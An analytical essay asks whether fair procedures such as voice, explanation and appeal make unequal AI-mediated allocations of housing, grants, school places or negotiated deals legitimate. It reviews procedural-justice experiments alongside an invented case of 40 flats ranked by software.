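# Does a fair process make AI-mediated allocations legitimate when outcomes stay unequal?

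## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI-mediated allocation is a division of goods or burdens in which software ranks people, matches them to places, divides things among them or bargains for them, with or without final human approval. Some people end up with less than others. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people react better to a result, even a bad one, when they think the process was fair. This is called the fair process effect, a name that Bobocel and Gosse's history of the research, *Procedural Justice*, traces to a 1979 paper by Robert Folger and colleagues.

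Whether people accept a result and whether the result is rightful are separate questions. One hopeful view treats them as one. It holds that an unequal result is legitimate if the people affected had voice and acknowledgment and gave their consent. Voice is a chance to put their views or evidence to whoever decides. Acknowledgment is conduct that shows the decider noticed and counted their claim and their loss. Consent is an informed and voluntary agreement, made while they still have a real alternative. This view appeals to people who run such systems, since a hearing usually costs less than another block of flats.

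### Ranking, matching, dividing, bargaining

Ranking software orders applicants or sorts them into those who pass and those who fail. In *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), a guest commentary on the Californian news site CalMatters, the writer complains that automated systems often sway rental companies' decisions and leave rejected families with little recourse. Governments also use pass-or-fail systems. South Africa introduced automated vetting of claims for its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020. The High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, as legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

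Matching software takes people's stated preferences and assigns each person a place. Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, estimated what different assignment rules would do for 898 Seattle students and 11 schools. Some rules use only the order in which a student lists the schools, while others also use how much more the student wants one than another. When a rule used that extra information and was limited only by the number of places, the average student's gain was equivalent to moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from their worst school to their favourite. Adding the fairness condition that no student should prefer another student's set of chances reduced the gain by about a fifth.

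Spliddit is a website that runs fair-division algorithms, which divide things among people with a mathematical guarantee about the result, for instance that nobody would rather have someone else's share. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 groups use Spliddit to split goods. They showed participants how the algorithm had produced the division, then let each group discuss and change it.

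Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend and a Claude model as agent. The agents posted items, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human stepping in. Anthropic also ran three practice versions of the market, and in two of them each participant had a fifty-fifty chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Among items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12.

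Employees rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 for Haiku's and 4.05 for Opus's on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant a deal was balanced. They did not know which model had worked for them, and the goods in the two mixed markets never changed hands, so nobody had actually lost anything when they filled in the survey. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who judges fairness by people's answers, because the disadvantaged employees did not notice their disadvantage.

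### Forty flats

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A city has 40 flats to let and 100 households that want one, 50 from the north of the city and 50 from the south. Software ranks the households, and the top 40 get flats. These 40 include 28 of the northern households (56%) and 12 of the southern ones (24%). The other 60 households, 22 northern and 38 southern, get nothing.

An even split of 20 and 20 would also leave 60 households without a flat. To reach it, the city would have to replace eight northern winners with eight southern households. With only 40 flats, a different procedure can change which households go without, but not how many.

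A household that lost can say that the result is unfavourable, because it wanted a flat and didn't get one. All 60 losing households have this complaint. Psychologists use the term outcome favourability for how far a result matches what a person wanted, whether or not the result is fair. A southern household can add that the result is unequal, since the south got fewer than half as many flats as the north. To argue that the result is unfair, a household needs, beyond the numbers, a standard for who ought to get a flat and some reason to think the list departs from it.

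People do distinguish between these complaints. The management scholar Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, cites hundreds of studies in which judgements of fairness were distinct from satisfaction with the outcome. But people disagree about which standard of fairness to apply. The equity view, which goes back to J. Stacy Adams in the 1960s, holds that what I get should be in the same proportion to what I put in as it is for other people. The usual rivals are equal shares and shares according to need. In *Rawlsian equity*, Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026) retell an old story about four children who want one flute. One repaired it, one is the previous owner's daughter, one plays the flute, and one has far fewer toys than the others. Their claims rest on reward, prior right, fitness and compensation, respectively. The three economists think only compensation really applies to public housing,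 because the families did not build the flats, have no earlier claim to them, and are not better or worse at living in them.

A city need not agree. It might rank by years on the waiting list, which is closer to reward. The choice affects how to interpret 28 and 12. If the city ranks by need and northern households really are more crowded, the result is unequal and quite possibly fair. If it ranks by waiting time and the southern housing office lost half its old files, the same result is unfair by the city's own standard, and a southern family may never find out why.

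Researchers disagree about how much people mind inequality itself. Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom, in an abstract reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, argue that people are bothered by unfairness and that there is no evidence they are bothered by economic inequality as such. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, count aversion to inequality among the motives that sustain cooperation and predict support for redistribution. They also report that people find inequality among their own coworkers considerably more unfair than inequality at large. That would suggest that a southern household cares most about neighbours in the same queue, though nobody has tested this on housing lists.

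### Acceptance, belief and right

Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision. Researchers measure it by asking people or watching what they do. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decider has the right to decide and that people ought to obey. Normative legitimacy is having that right, whatever anyone believes.

People can easily accept a decision without believing that the institution had the right to make it. A southern household that does not appeal may think the housing office is entitled to run the list, or it may think the list is corrupt but be unable to afford a lawyer. A count of appeals does not distinguish between these cases. People may also appeal a ruling without doubting that the court was entitled to make it.

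Philosophers care about the difference between whether people believe an authority has the right to decide and whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it, with writers who use the word to mean that the power is justified. Having the right to decide is also different from deciding justly. A city might have the right to allocate its 40 flats and still allocate them unjustly. John Rawls thought that legitimate institutions could be unjust, but that just institutions were always legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks justice and legitimacy can each exist without the other, since a state might impose a good social order in an improper way.

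Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think writers on automated decisions move far too readily from people believing a system has the right to decide to concluding that it does. They think software makes this mistake worse because people stop questioning systems they meet every day, calculation looks objective, and owners often keep the workings secret, which leaves the public little to judge by. They add that others besides the official who uses a system exercise power through it. The firm that designed the flats software and set its weights helped decide who got a home, though it may never have had any authority over housing.

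Part of the difficulty is that "legitimacy" has more than one meaning. Fehr and Wu's glossary defines "procedural legitimacy" as the extent to which people regard results as acceptable because they think the procedures were fair. That is a sensible thing to measure, but it is a form of acceptance. A reader who treats a finding about it as a finding about legitimacy in the sense used in political philosophy will draw a conclusion the finding doesn't support.

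### What psychologists count as a fair procedure

Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision rather than what the decision gives each person. Experimental work on it began in the early 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes. They divided a dispute into a phase in which the parties present evidence and a phase in which someone gives a verdict. They called control over the evidence "process control". Control over the verdict is "outcome control", which other researchers call "decision control".

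Bobocel and Gosse report that disputants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, even when a third party fully controlled the verdict, because they thought those procedures were fairer. People in those studies therefore favoured the American adversary trial over the European inquisitorial one. A judge decides in both, but the parties control how evidence is presented only in the adversary trial. Folger later renamed this kind of control, known as process control, "voice".

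Both kinds of control carry over to software. Lee and colleagues suggest that process control could mean letting people choose the input data or influence the rules, and that outcome control could mean letting them appeal or modify the results. They note that in a group, one person's control affects everybody else. With the flats, if the household in 41st place wins its appeal and moves up, the household in 40th place loses its flat.

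Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how people share out rewards, proposed a longer list in 1980. He thought people would judge a procedure fairer the better it kept six rules, which for the flats come to something like this:

- Consistency: the same criteria apply to every household, this year and next.
- Bias suppression: nobody who sets the weights or signs the list has a stake in it or a fixed idea about southerners.
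- Accuracy: the ranking uses good information, which means finding those lost files.
- Correctability: a household with a wrong score can get it changed.
- Representativeness: the concerns of every affected group, south as well as north, shape the criteria.
- Ethicality: the method fits the moral values of the people it ranks, so it does not, say, mark a family down for a relative's debts.

Software easily satisfies the consistency rule, but it will apply a corrupted file just as consistently, so doing well on one rule is little evidence of doing well on the others. Leventhal was mostly speculating, as Bobocel and Gosse note, but later work supported him fairly well. When Jerald Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, they named consistent standards and the ability to appeal, and added two-way communication. The great majority of experiments,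 however, varied only voice, so in the laboratory "fair process" has largely meant that people were asked for their views before a decision was made.

Researchers now most often use a questionnaire from Colquitt, who in 2001 separated four dimensions of justice. Distributive justice is whether the shares follow the right standard. Procedural justice covers voice and most of Leventhal's rules. Interpersonal justice is respectful and proper treatment, and informational justice is honest and adequate explanation. The last three describe the process, though some psychologists would count respectful treatment as part of procedural justice. In Colquitt's review, distributive and procedural scores typically correlate in the .50s, so people who think their share was fair tend to think the procedure was fair too. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey which opinion produced the other.

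The questionnaire is also limited because it measures how far deciders kept the rules but not how far they broke them, as Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adding the “In” to Justice*. They interviewed 50 executive MBA students twice, a month apart, about fair and unfair treatment by supervisors. Hostility and distraction came up more often with unfair treatment than with fair treatment. A southern household might give the lowest mark for voice because nobody asked its opinion or because an official told it to be quiet, and it would probably react differently to the two.

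### The claim in three steps

The claim that a fair process makes an unequal allocation legitimate needs all of the following to hold.

1. A fair process raises acceptance among the people who lose.
2. It does so for reasons other than the hope of a better result.
3. This makes the allocation rightful.

Experiments can test whether a fair process makes losers more willing to accept a result. The answer will depend on the size of the loss, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue in *An integrative framework* that process and outcome favourability change each other's effects. Fehr and Wu still list it as unsolved when a result becomes so severe that a fair procedure stops helping, and missing out on a home could well be that severe.

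The reasons for acceptance are harder to establish. Thibaut and Walker, like Leventhal, assumed that people want a fair procedure because it makes a fair result more likely. If that is the only reason, the southern household values its hearing only as a means of getting a flat. *An Overview of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano and Rupp, 2003) describes this motive and two others. People may care about fair treatment because it shows that they count as members of the group, or because they think fairness is right in itself.

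A household that goes along with a decision because it expects to do well next time will stop when it learns that the city has no more flats to let, but one that felt the city had taken it seriously might continue.

Cropanzano and Rupp base their case for the moral motive on experiments in which people gave up money to punish a teammate who had divided things unfairly in the past, although the two were anonymous, would never meet again, and the teammate would not learn of the punishment. Self-interest and the wish to belong do not easily explain this behavior. But these people were punishing someone else's unfair division, and the experiments did not test whether the same conscience would make them content with a fair loss of their own.

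No experiment can settle whether the allocation is rightful. All 60 losing households could tell a survey that they were content and believed the city had listened, while the southern files were still missing and the 12 were still wrong. Inferring from their contentment that the list is rightful requires an argument about what lets a procedure justify its own result, and another about who was entitled to run the list. Rawls's distinction between kinds of procedural justice is relevant to the first.

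## How much process counts against outcome

A fair procedure can make losers more willing to accept a result only if they notice that it was fair and if its fairness changes how they react. Researchers have usually studied these two steps separately. The social psychologist Kees van den Bos proposed reserving "voice effect" for a procedure's effect on perceived fairness, and "fair process effect" for the effect of perceived fairness on people's reactions. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) note in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that the combined effect has no name. A city that improves its procedure to win acceptance is relying on this combined effect. It can be small even when each separate effect seems substantial, because multiplying two fractions gives a number smaller than either.

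### Losers look harder at the procedure

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples from studies of procedure and outcome together, with participants including litigants, laid-off workers and students doing clerical tasks for pay. Usually, a fair procedure mattered more to people who had done badly than to people who had done well, and the outcome mattered less to people when the procedure was fair.

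One of the samples came from a factory that froze pay for a year. Half of the 173 employees in the study attended workshops where they learned that managers had weighed employees' concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Financial hardship went with lower trust in the company and lower commitment to it among employees who did not attend, but it had no relation to either among those who did. In another study, Jerald Greenberg gave 102 students a clerical task, underpaid some of them, and measured how much money they stole. Students stole most when he had both underpaid them and treated them unfairly, either by setting the pay on a poor basis or by telling them about it insensitively. Greenberg's result deserves more weight than most here because he measured what people did, while most of the other studies asked people how they felt.

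Brockner and Wiesenfeld think losers care more about process because people generally expect decent treatment and decent results. A bad result sends them looking for an explanation, and the procedure is an obvious place to look. Winners have less reason to investigate. The psychologist Robert Folger adds that people feel resentment only when they can easily imagine a better result and the procedure fails to justify the one they got. Both conditions hold for a southern family whose file the housing office lost.

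The same reasoning implies that the effect should be weaker in people who expected to lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld give the examples of employees at firms with a record of unfairness and people who regularly experience injustice. If southern households have come to expect nothing from the housing office, a fair hearing may do less for them than for northern losers who had counted on a flat. This is a prediction from the theory that Brockner and Wiesenfeld do not test in their review.

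The review establishes the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, from theft to commitment to an employer. They also name five studies that found no such pattern and three in which the outcome mattered more under a fair procedure. They checked whether the pattern arose because winners were already so content that a fair procedure could not please them further. This cannot explain much, because winners who had experienced an unfair procedure rarely gave ratings near the top of the scale.

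### Losing fairly can lower self-esteem

The pattern reverses when researchers ask people about themselves. In *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002) had 240 students imagine applying for a job. Some read that the committee had used sound interviews and formed an accurate impression of them, and others that it had used bad interviews and formed an inaccurate one. Among students who imagined getting the job, self-esteem averaged 4.38 on a five-point scale after the accurate procedure and 3.77 after the inaccurate one. Among those who imagined a rejection, it averaged 3.28 after the accurate procedure and 3.51 after the inaccurate one.

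The proposed explanation is that rejected applicants can blame a careless committee, but have only themselves to blame if the committee got everything right. The drop disappeared when the researchers varied respect instead of accuracy. Rejected applicants averaged 3.40 after a respectful letter and 3.34 after a disrespectful one. A polite letter doesn't cause the rejection, so it gives the applicant no reason to conclude that the rejection was deserved.

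I would not put much weight on the 0.23 difference between 3.28 and 3.51. The statistical test covered the whole pattern, not that difference alone, and nobody had actually applied for anything.

The other studies also have problems. In one, 111 students took a management test and received invented feedback. One version of the procedure was meant to seem fair and the other unfair, but students rated them almost the same for fairness (4.24 and 4.29), so the analysis had to rely on how fair each student thought the procedure was. A survey of 276 police officers found the predicted pattern, but it explained very little of the variation in their self-esteem.

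The most useful of the four is a survey of 229 dental hygienists in Kentucky, because both patterns appeared in the same people. When hygienists thought the dentist made decisions fairly, their rewards had less effect on their commitment to the practice and more effect on how well they thought they did their jobs. An accurate housing list could have a similar effect. If the city ranks households by how reliably they have paid rent, a correct low rank is a judgement on the family. A low rank on a list based on need would presumably hurt less.

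### Views of the result and views of the decider

Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, pooled 183 laboratory and workplace studies of fairness in organisations. People's satisfaction with an outcome correlated at .52 with thinking their share was fair and at .40 with thinking the procedure was fair, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their evaluations of the person in authority, such as a supervisor, correlated at .53 with thinking their share was fair and at .56 with thinking the procedure was fair.

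These gaps look modest because people who think their share is fair usually think the procedure was fair too. To separate the two opinions, the researchers put all four dimensions of justice into one regression, which estimates how much each dimension matters once the others are accounted for. For satisfaction with the outcome, the fairness of the share had a weight of .54 and the procedure .17. For opinions of management in general, the share had .11, the procedure .30 and adequate explanation .44. A household that doesn't get a flat might therefore think better of the housing office after a fair procedure and a proper explanation, but still be nearly as unhappy about the result.

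This evidence has two limitations. The studies measured whether people thought their share was fair, not whether it favoured them, so someone who lost out on a flat but agreed that another person needed it more would rate the result as fair. The same person also usually answered both sets of questions, which Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge can inflate the correlations.

### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

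Esaiasson and colleagues set out to measure the full effect of an actual procedure on people's acceptance of a decision, and to compare it with the effect of getting the decision they wanted. They ran 27 main experiments and one further check. Eighteen of the 27 were vignettes, in which people read about a situation and imagined themselves in it. Most concerned whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. Participants said whether they favoured a ban, read that experts, councillors or voters in a referendum might decide, and then learned who had decided and what the decision was. People whose preference matched the decision counted as winners.

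The other nine experiments took place in 33 high school classes with 698 pupils. The researchers gave each class a sum of money, averaging the equivalent of $290, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The pupils stated a preference, discussed the options for about twenty minutes, and stated a preference again. A randomly assigned procedure, such as a class vote or a decision by experts, then determined how the money would be used. In both kinds of experiment, people rated on seven-point scales how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

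In the causal model behind the analysis, the procedure affects how fair people think the process was, and perceived fairness affects whether they accept the decision. Getting one's way also affects acceptance, both directly and because people who got what they wanted think the process was fairer. The model also includes a direct effect of procedure on acceptance, which should be close to zero according to the theory. An indirect effect is the product of the effects along its route, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

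Experiment 1 used 312 adults recruited from travellers at Gothenburg's central station. It compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by expert administrators. The effects below are on scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

| | Referendum instead of experts | Getting one's way |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.196 |
| Effect of perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.378 |
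| Indirect effect on acceptance (the two multiplied) | 0.108 | 0.074 |
| Direct effect on acceptance | −0.011 | 0.323 |
| Total effect on acceptance | 0.097 | 0.397 |

On the original seven-point scale, holding a referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 of a point, while getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance by about 2.4 points. The procedure changed people's opinion of the process, and those who saw the process as fairer were more accepting of the decision, but the procedure's overall effect on acceptance was only about a tenth of the scale.

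The table also shows why surveys of losers are hard to interpret. Getting one's way raised perceived fairness by 0.196, more than two-thirds of the effect of actually changing the procedure. The outcome affected perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 experiments. So when a losing household tells the city that the process was unfair, it may have found a fault in the process, or it may mostly be reacting to having lost.

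Esaiasson and colleagues summarize the outcome's total effect as consistently about twice that of the procedure, but their own estimates suggest a wider gap. In experiment 1 the ratio is about four to one, and only three of the 27 ratios are close to two to one. The unweighted average estimate is 0.04 for procedure and 0.33 for outcome. That average is crude, because it gives an experiment on 57 people the same weight as one on 312 and includes some variations, such as choosing representatives by lottery instead of election, that were unlikely to make anyone feel better treated. Still, the outcome's total effect was statistically significant in every experiment, and the procedure's in seven.

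Procedure had a comparatively large effect in one of the classroom experiments, where researchers tampered with the vote in some classes by forcing a second ballot to help the losing option. An honest vote raised pupils' acceptance by 0.135, compared with 0.249 for getting their way. Letting pupils discuss the question before an expert decided it raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. People may react more to visible rigging than to improvements in a process, but a single experiment on tampering is weak evidence.

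### Whether the challenge extends to a housing list

Most of the participants were high school students between 16 and 19, but that turned out to matter little. The researchers' final check used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a live political dispute over whether municipalities should be able to ban begging. Deciding by referendum instead of by the local council raised acceptance by 0.024, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, while getting the decision one wanted raised it by 0.416.

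The measure of acceptance is more open to criticism, because nobody observed whether the losers complied. The classroom experiments included a question about whether pupils would go along with the decision or work against it, and the results were similar, but these were still only answers on a form. Greenberg's results with underpaid students suggest that procedure can change conduct, but the Swedish experiments can't confirm or contradict that.

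The vignettes may also exaggerate how much losing matters. When students only imagined a decision about the charity and the party, the effect of getting their way was 0.508 and 0.526. In the comparable experiments with real classes and money at stake, it was 0.176, 0.262 and 0.155. Real disappointment over a party was apparently milder than imagined disappointment. The procedure still had little effect in those classroom experiments, ranging from −0.040 to 0.071. Housing also matters more to people than a party does, and Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, in which procedures made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them.

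The most serious objection is that these experiments involved policy decisions. A ban on religious symbols applies to everyone in the municipality. Nobody ranks the voters or handles their individual cases, so the experiments could hardly test whether a procedure judges a particular person accurately or treats them with respect. The psychologists Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Allan Lind have suggested that procedure matters less when people react collectively to a policy than when an authority decides about them personally. A housing list involves both, since the city adopts one ranking rule for everybody and then turns down particular families.

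Esaiasson and colleagues note that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found far larger effects from outcomes than from procedures. The experimenters tended to treat the outcome effect as a check that subjects had noticed whether they won or lost, and focused on procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues also looked for Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, in which procedure matters most to losers, and found no sign of it. That could be because policy decisions differ from individual ones, or because the pattern is less dependable than Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review suggested. Testing individual allocations such as housing with the same design would help to settle this, but nobody has done so.

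Defenders of procedure can point to a much larger literature, including research on police and courts. The law professors Bowers and Robinson, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, describe the researchers' claim that people who think the criminal justice system is fair may obey the law more, cooperate more with officials and defer even to decisions that go against them. Much of the evidence for such claims is correlational, comparing people's opinions of a procedure with their other reactions. Of the 500 journal articles on procedural fairness that Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed in 2009, 52 reported experiments on actual procedures, and only three of those looked at whether people accepted the decision.

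One of the samples in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, people who had dealt with police stations and courts, is of this type. Tom Tyler studied how their views of the procedure's fairness related to their feelings about the authorities. A driver who talks his way out of a fine may call the officer fair and think well of the police. A survey would then show that perceived fairness and support go together, even though avoiding the fine explains both. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review and Colquitt's both include experiments, so the objection weakens the case for procedure but doesn't refute it.

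Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures might build trust in an authority over years, even if they do little to make people accept any one decision. This is consistent with Colquitt's regressions, in which procedure counted for more in opinions of management than in satisfaction with the outcome.

### When people think one result is morally required

The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that procedure loses most of its influence when people believe that morality demands a particular result. She calls such a position a moral mandate and describes it as an expression of values central to a person's identity, which people are therefore strongly motivated to protect (Skitka, 2002).

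Skitka (2001) reports evidence from studies of criminal trials. In one, people thought it unfair to convict a defendant they believed innocent, or to acquit one they believed guilty, whether or not the investigation and trial had been fair. In another, people considered a guilty defendant's death equally fair whether it followed a trial or was caused by vigilantes. The procedure mattered only when the defendant's guilt was unclear.

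Napier and Tyler (2008) challenged this in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, starting from the large body of research in which people accept decisions they consider neither advantageous nor fair if the procedure was just. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that the evidence still supported their view. When people have strong moral convictions, they wrote, acceptance depends primarily on whether the morally "correct" result comes about. "Often" and "primarily" leave room for procedure to matter, so the disagreement is partly about how much influence it keeps.

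Most applicants for a flat are probably nearer to the unclear cases. It is hard to say whether the family in 40th place deserves a home more than the family in 41st, and an applicant with no firm answer may be willing to let a good procedure decide. But if Skitka is right, a better hearing will do little for a southern household convinced that the city has cheated its part of town, as long as the south has 12 flats and the north 28.

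### The 60 losing households

If the results of experiment 1 carried over to the housing list, a better procedure would raise each losing household's acceptance by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, and getting a flat would raise it by about 2.4. The better procedure would therefore close about a quarter of the gap between losers and winners, or about 6 per cent using the figures from the national sample. The true figure for housing might be higher, because the city deals with each family individually, or lower, because a home matters far more than a ban on begging.

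Procedure looks more important when the city adds up its effects across families. Moving a flat from a northern household to a southern one raises acceptance in one family and lowers it in another, and if the model is right, the two changes cancel out. A better procedure raises acceptance among all 60 families who don't get a flat. With the estimates from experiment 1, their combined gain is 60 × 0.097, or about 5.8, as much as the city would gain by finding flats for 15 more families. With the national sample's estimates, the equivalent is three or four families.

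This calculation covers only how households would answer a questionnaire. Fifteen more flats would house 15 families, but the better procedure would leave the same 60 looking for somewhere to live.

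## Voice before the decision and appeal after it

A household that wants one of the 40 flats could describe its circumstances to the housing office before the software ranks anyone. After the list comes out, it could complain to an official who listens but cannot change the list, or appeal to someone who can move it up. Describing its circumstances and complaining are forms of voice, and the appeal is outcome control.

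Voice can still affect the result. A household that shows its file is missing may well get a flat, but the office remains free to ignore what the household says. A city can therefore offer voice to all 100 households without promising anything, whereas every successful appeal takes a flat from another household.

People may want voice because it could improve their result, which is the instrumental explanation. The group-value explanation, which Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed in the 1980s, is that being heard shows people that they matter.

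The two explanations make different predictions about a hearing that cannot change the decision. If people want only a better result, the hearing has no value to them, but if they also want to know that they count, it still has some.

### Speaking too late to matter

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They asked 179 undergraduates to draw up schedules, with a goal of 10. Some students gave their opinion of the goal before the experimenter set it, some gave it afterwards, and some had no chance to give it. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none. This made nine groups of about 20 students each.

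Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke only afterwards and then those who had no say. The control students said they felt over the goal accounted for some of the benefit of voice, but not all of it.

Comparing students who spoke too late with students who never spoke gives better evidence for the group-value explanation, because neither group could affect the goal. The students who spoke too late may have hoped that the experimenter would relent, but the analysis of perceived control makes it unlikely that this hope explains the whole difference between the groups.

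The advantage of speaking early is harder to interpret. Everyone ended up with the same goal, but only the students who spoke beforehand had a goal that appeared to drop, from 12 schedules to 10. They may have rated the procedure highly because they spoke in time, or because they thought they had won a concession. An experiment that left the goal at 12 after listening to them would have separated these explanations.

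The experiment measured how fair students thought the procedure was, and the students had little to lose. It gives a city some reason to hear households even after the list is final, but much less reason to expect that being heard will satisfy a family left without a home.

### Voice that never works

Robert Folger also described the opposite of the fair process effect, called the frustration effect. People who have a say but keep getting bad results can become angrier than people who never had a say. Having a say leads people to expect that they can make a difference, and when nothing changes they may conclude that the hearing was a sham.

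The frustration effect and Lind's result are compatible, because Lind's students spoke only once, to someone they had no reason to distrust. A southern household that has attended a hearing every year for five years and missed out every time has much better evidence of whether speaking there makes a difference. Another invitation to speak could insult that household, though the same invitation might please a new applicant.

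Software makes it easy to give people a voice that has no effect on the decision. A city could put a comment box on its application form and collect statements from all 100 households without anyone reading them. If the ranking model uses only ten facts about each household, a statement about an eleventh cannot affect the list. Some people may also doubt that a machine can hear them at all, which is a separate question for the experiments on AI judges.

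### Letting people adjust an algorithm's division

The fullest test of these ideas on software is the Spliddit study by Lee and colleagues. Its 71 participants, in 23 groups of two to seven, divided snacks and drinks that cost $1 to $5 each and took home what they got. Each person assigned points to the items to show how much they wanted them, and the software looked for the division with the highest product of everyone's points.

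That rule can favor an unequal division over an equal one. Suppose one division gives Ana items she values at 900 points and Ben items he values at 400, while another gives each of them items worth 550 points to them. The products of their points are 360,000 and 302,500, so the software selects the first division, although many people would choose the second.

After each of the study's three stages, participants rated the fairness of their own share and of the group's result from 1 to 7. In the first stage, they saw who had received what. In the second, they read a step-by-step explanation of the software's rules and then saw a table of everyone's points and items. In the third, each person could rearrange the division on a screen, and then the group discussed it and could agree on a new one.

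| Average fairness rating | First result | After the rules and everyone's points | After the chance to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, 44 people who first thought it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's result, 28 people who first thought it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, the other 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

Participants said in interviews that the explanation of the rules did not by itself make them trust the software or think the result fair. The researchers took no ratings between showing participants the rules and showing them the table of points, so the interviews are the only evidence for this finding.

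The table of points had a larger effect, improving some people's view of the result and worsening others'. One woman had received so many items that she wondered whether the other participant had given them to her because she was a woman. The table showed that he had wanted only certain kinds. Another woman was fairly satisfied until she saw that her total was much lower than everyone else's. People who had received their first choice sometimes lowered their ratings too, because they had assumed everyone else had received theirs and the table showed otherwise. The table also revealed disagreements over principle. One man had not objected to the rule when he read it, but after seeing the result he wanted the software to reduce the gap between the highest and lowest totals.

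The chance to adjust the division raised ratings in every row of the table. Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed anything, so most participants gave higher ratings to a division that had stayed the same. Neither the instrumental nor the group-value explanation quite fits what some of them described. Seventeen said they tried out other divisions and found that the software's might be the best available.

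Lee and colleagues conclude that outcome control improved perceived fairness universally, but their results are a little less favourable. People who were content at the start gave their own share about the same rating at the end as at the beginning (6.48 against 6.50). For them, the chance to adjust the outcome only reversed the drop in ratings caused by the table of points. The gains came from people who were unhappy at first. Some of them would probably have given higher ratings anyway, because a group selected for low scores includes some people whose scores were low by chance, and those scores tend to rise when people are asked again. Selection cannot explain the change across all 71 people, whose average rating of their own share went from 5.38 to 5.19 after they saw the table and then to 6.00 after they could adjust the outcome.

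A bigger problem is that every group went through the same three stages in the same order. Because no one was randomly assigned to skip a stage, the researchers cannot rule out that people came to like the result, or one another, over a session of up to 70 minutes. The third stage also let people both discuss the division and change it, and a group that only discussed it might have been just as satisfied.

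The setting was also easier than a housing list. There were always at least one and a half times as many items as people, and participants could offer swaps face to face. One hundred households competing for 40 flats have too few flats to go around and little chance to swap. The city could still show them the limits of the allocation by publishing a tool that lets anyone change the ranking weights and see who gains and who loses. A southern family might discover that every plausible set of weights leaves it without a flat, or that most would give it one.

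Two other results suggest that such a tool could silence fair complaints. Twelve participants blamed a bad result on the people who had entered the points, and one said that "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". That belief helps whoever runs the software, whether or not the software is any good. The numbers also inhibited discussion. In one group, a participant wanted to give away their only item to someone who valued it more, but a third person pointed out how much this would lower the giver's total, and the group left the division unchanged. Seven people found it hard to say they were dissatisfied because, going by their points, they should have been happy. Lee and colleagues warn that a tool for exploring results can also create the illusion that an algorithm is fair.

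### An appeal against a refused loan

Snack-sharing groups could change the result themselves, but applicants for loans, jobs or flats usually have to ask someone else to do it. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how much being able to ask matters. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank uses software to assess loans and has just refused one.

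The researchers varied four things. Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday. The bank either only listed the information it had requested or explained the refusal, giving the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. An employee either played no part or checked cases in which the software had low confidence. Kim either had no right of appeal, could object and send new information to the same decider, or could ask an uninvolved person to decide afresh.

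Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly. They accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings, after excluding what the other factors explained. The right to appeal made people think the procedure was fairer and accounted for 14% of the variation in those ratings, calculated the same way. The kind of appeal made little difference, although people considered a new decision by a human more ethical.

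Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it made one. In an unplanned analysis, oversight slightly lowered ratings of the bank's consistency and freedom from bias. Yet 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement when invited to comment. Perhaps they wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody, and having an employee occasionally check the software's doubtful cases does not allow that.
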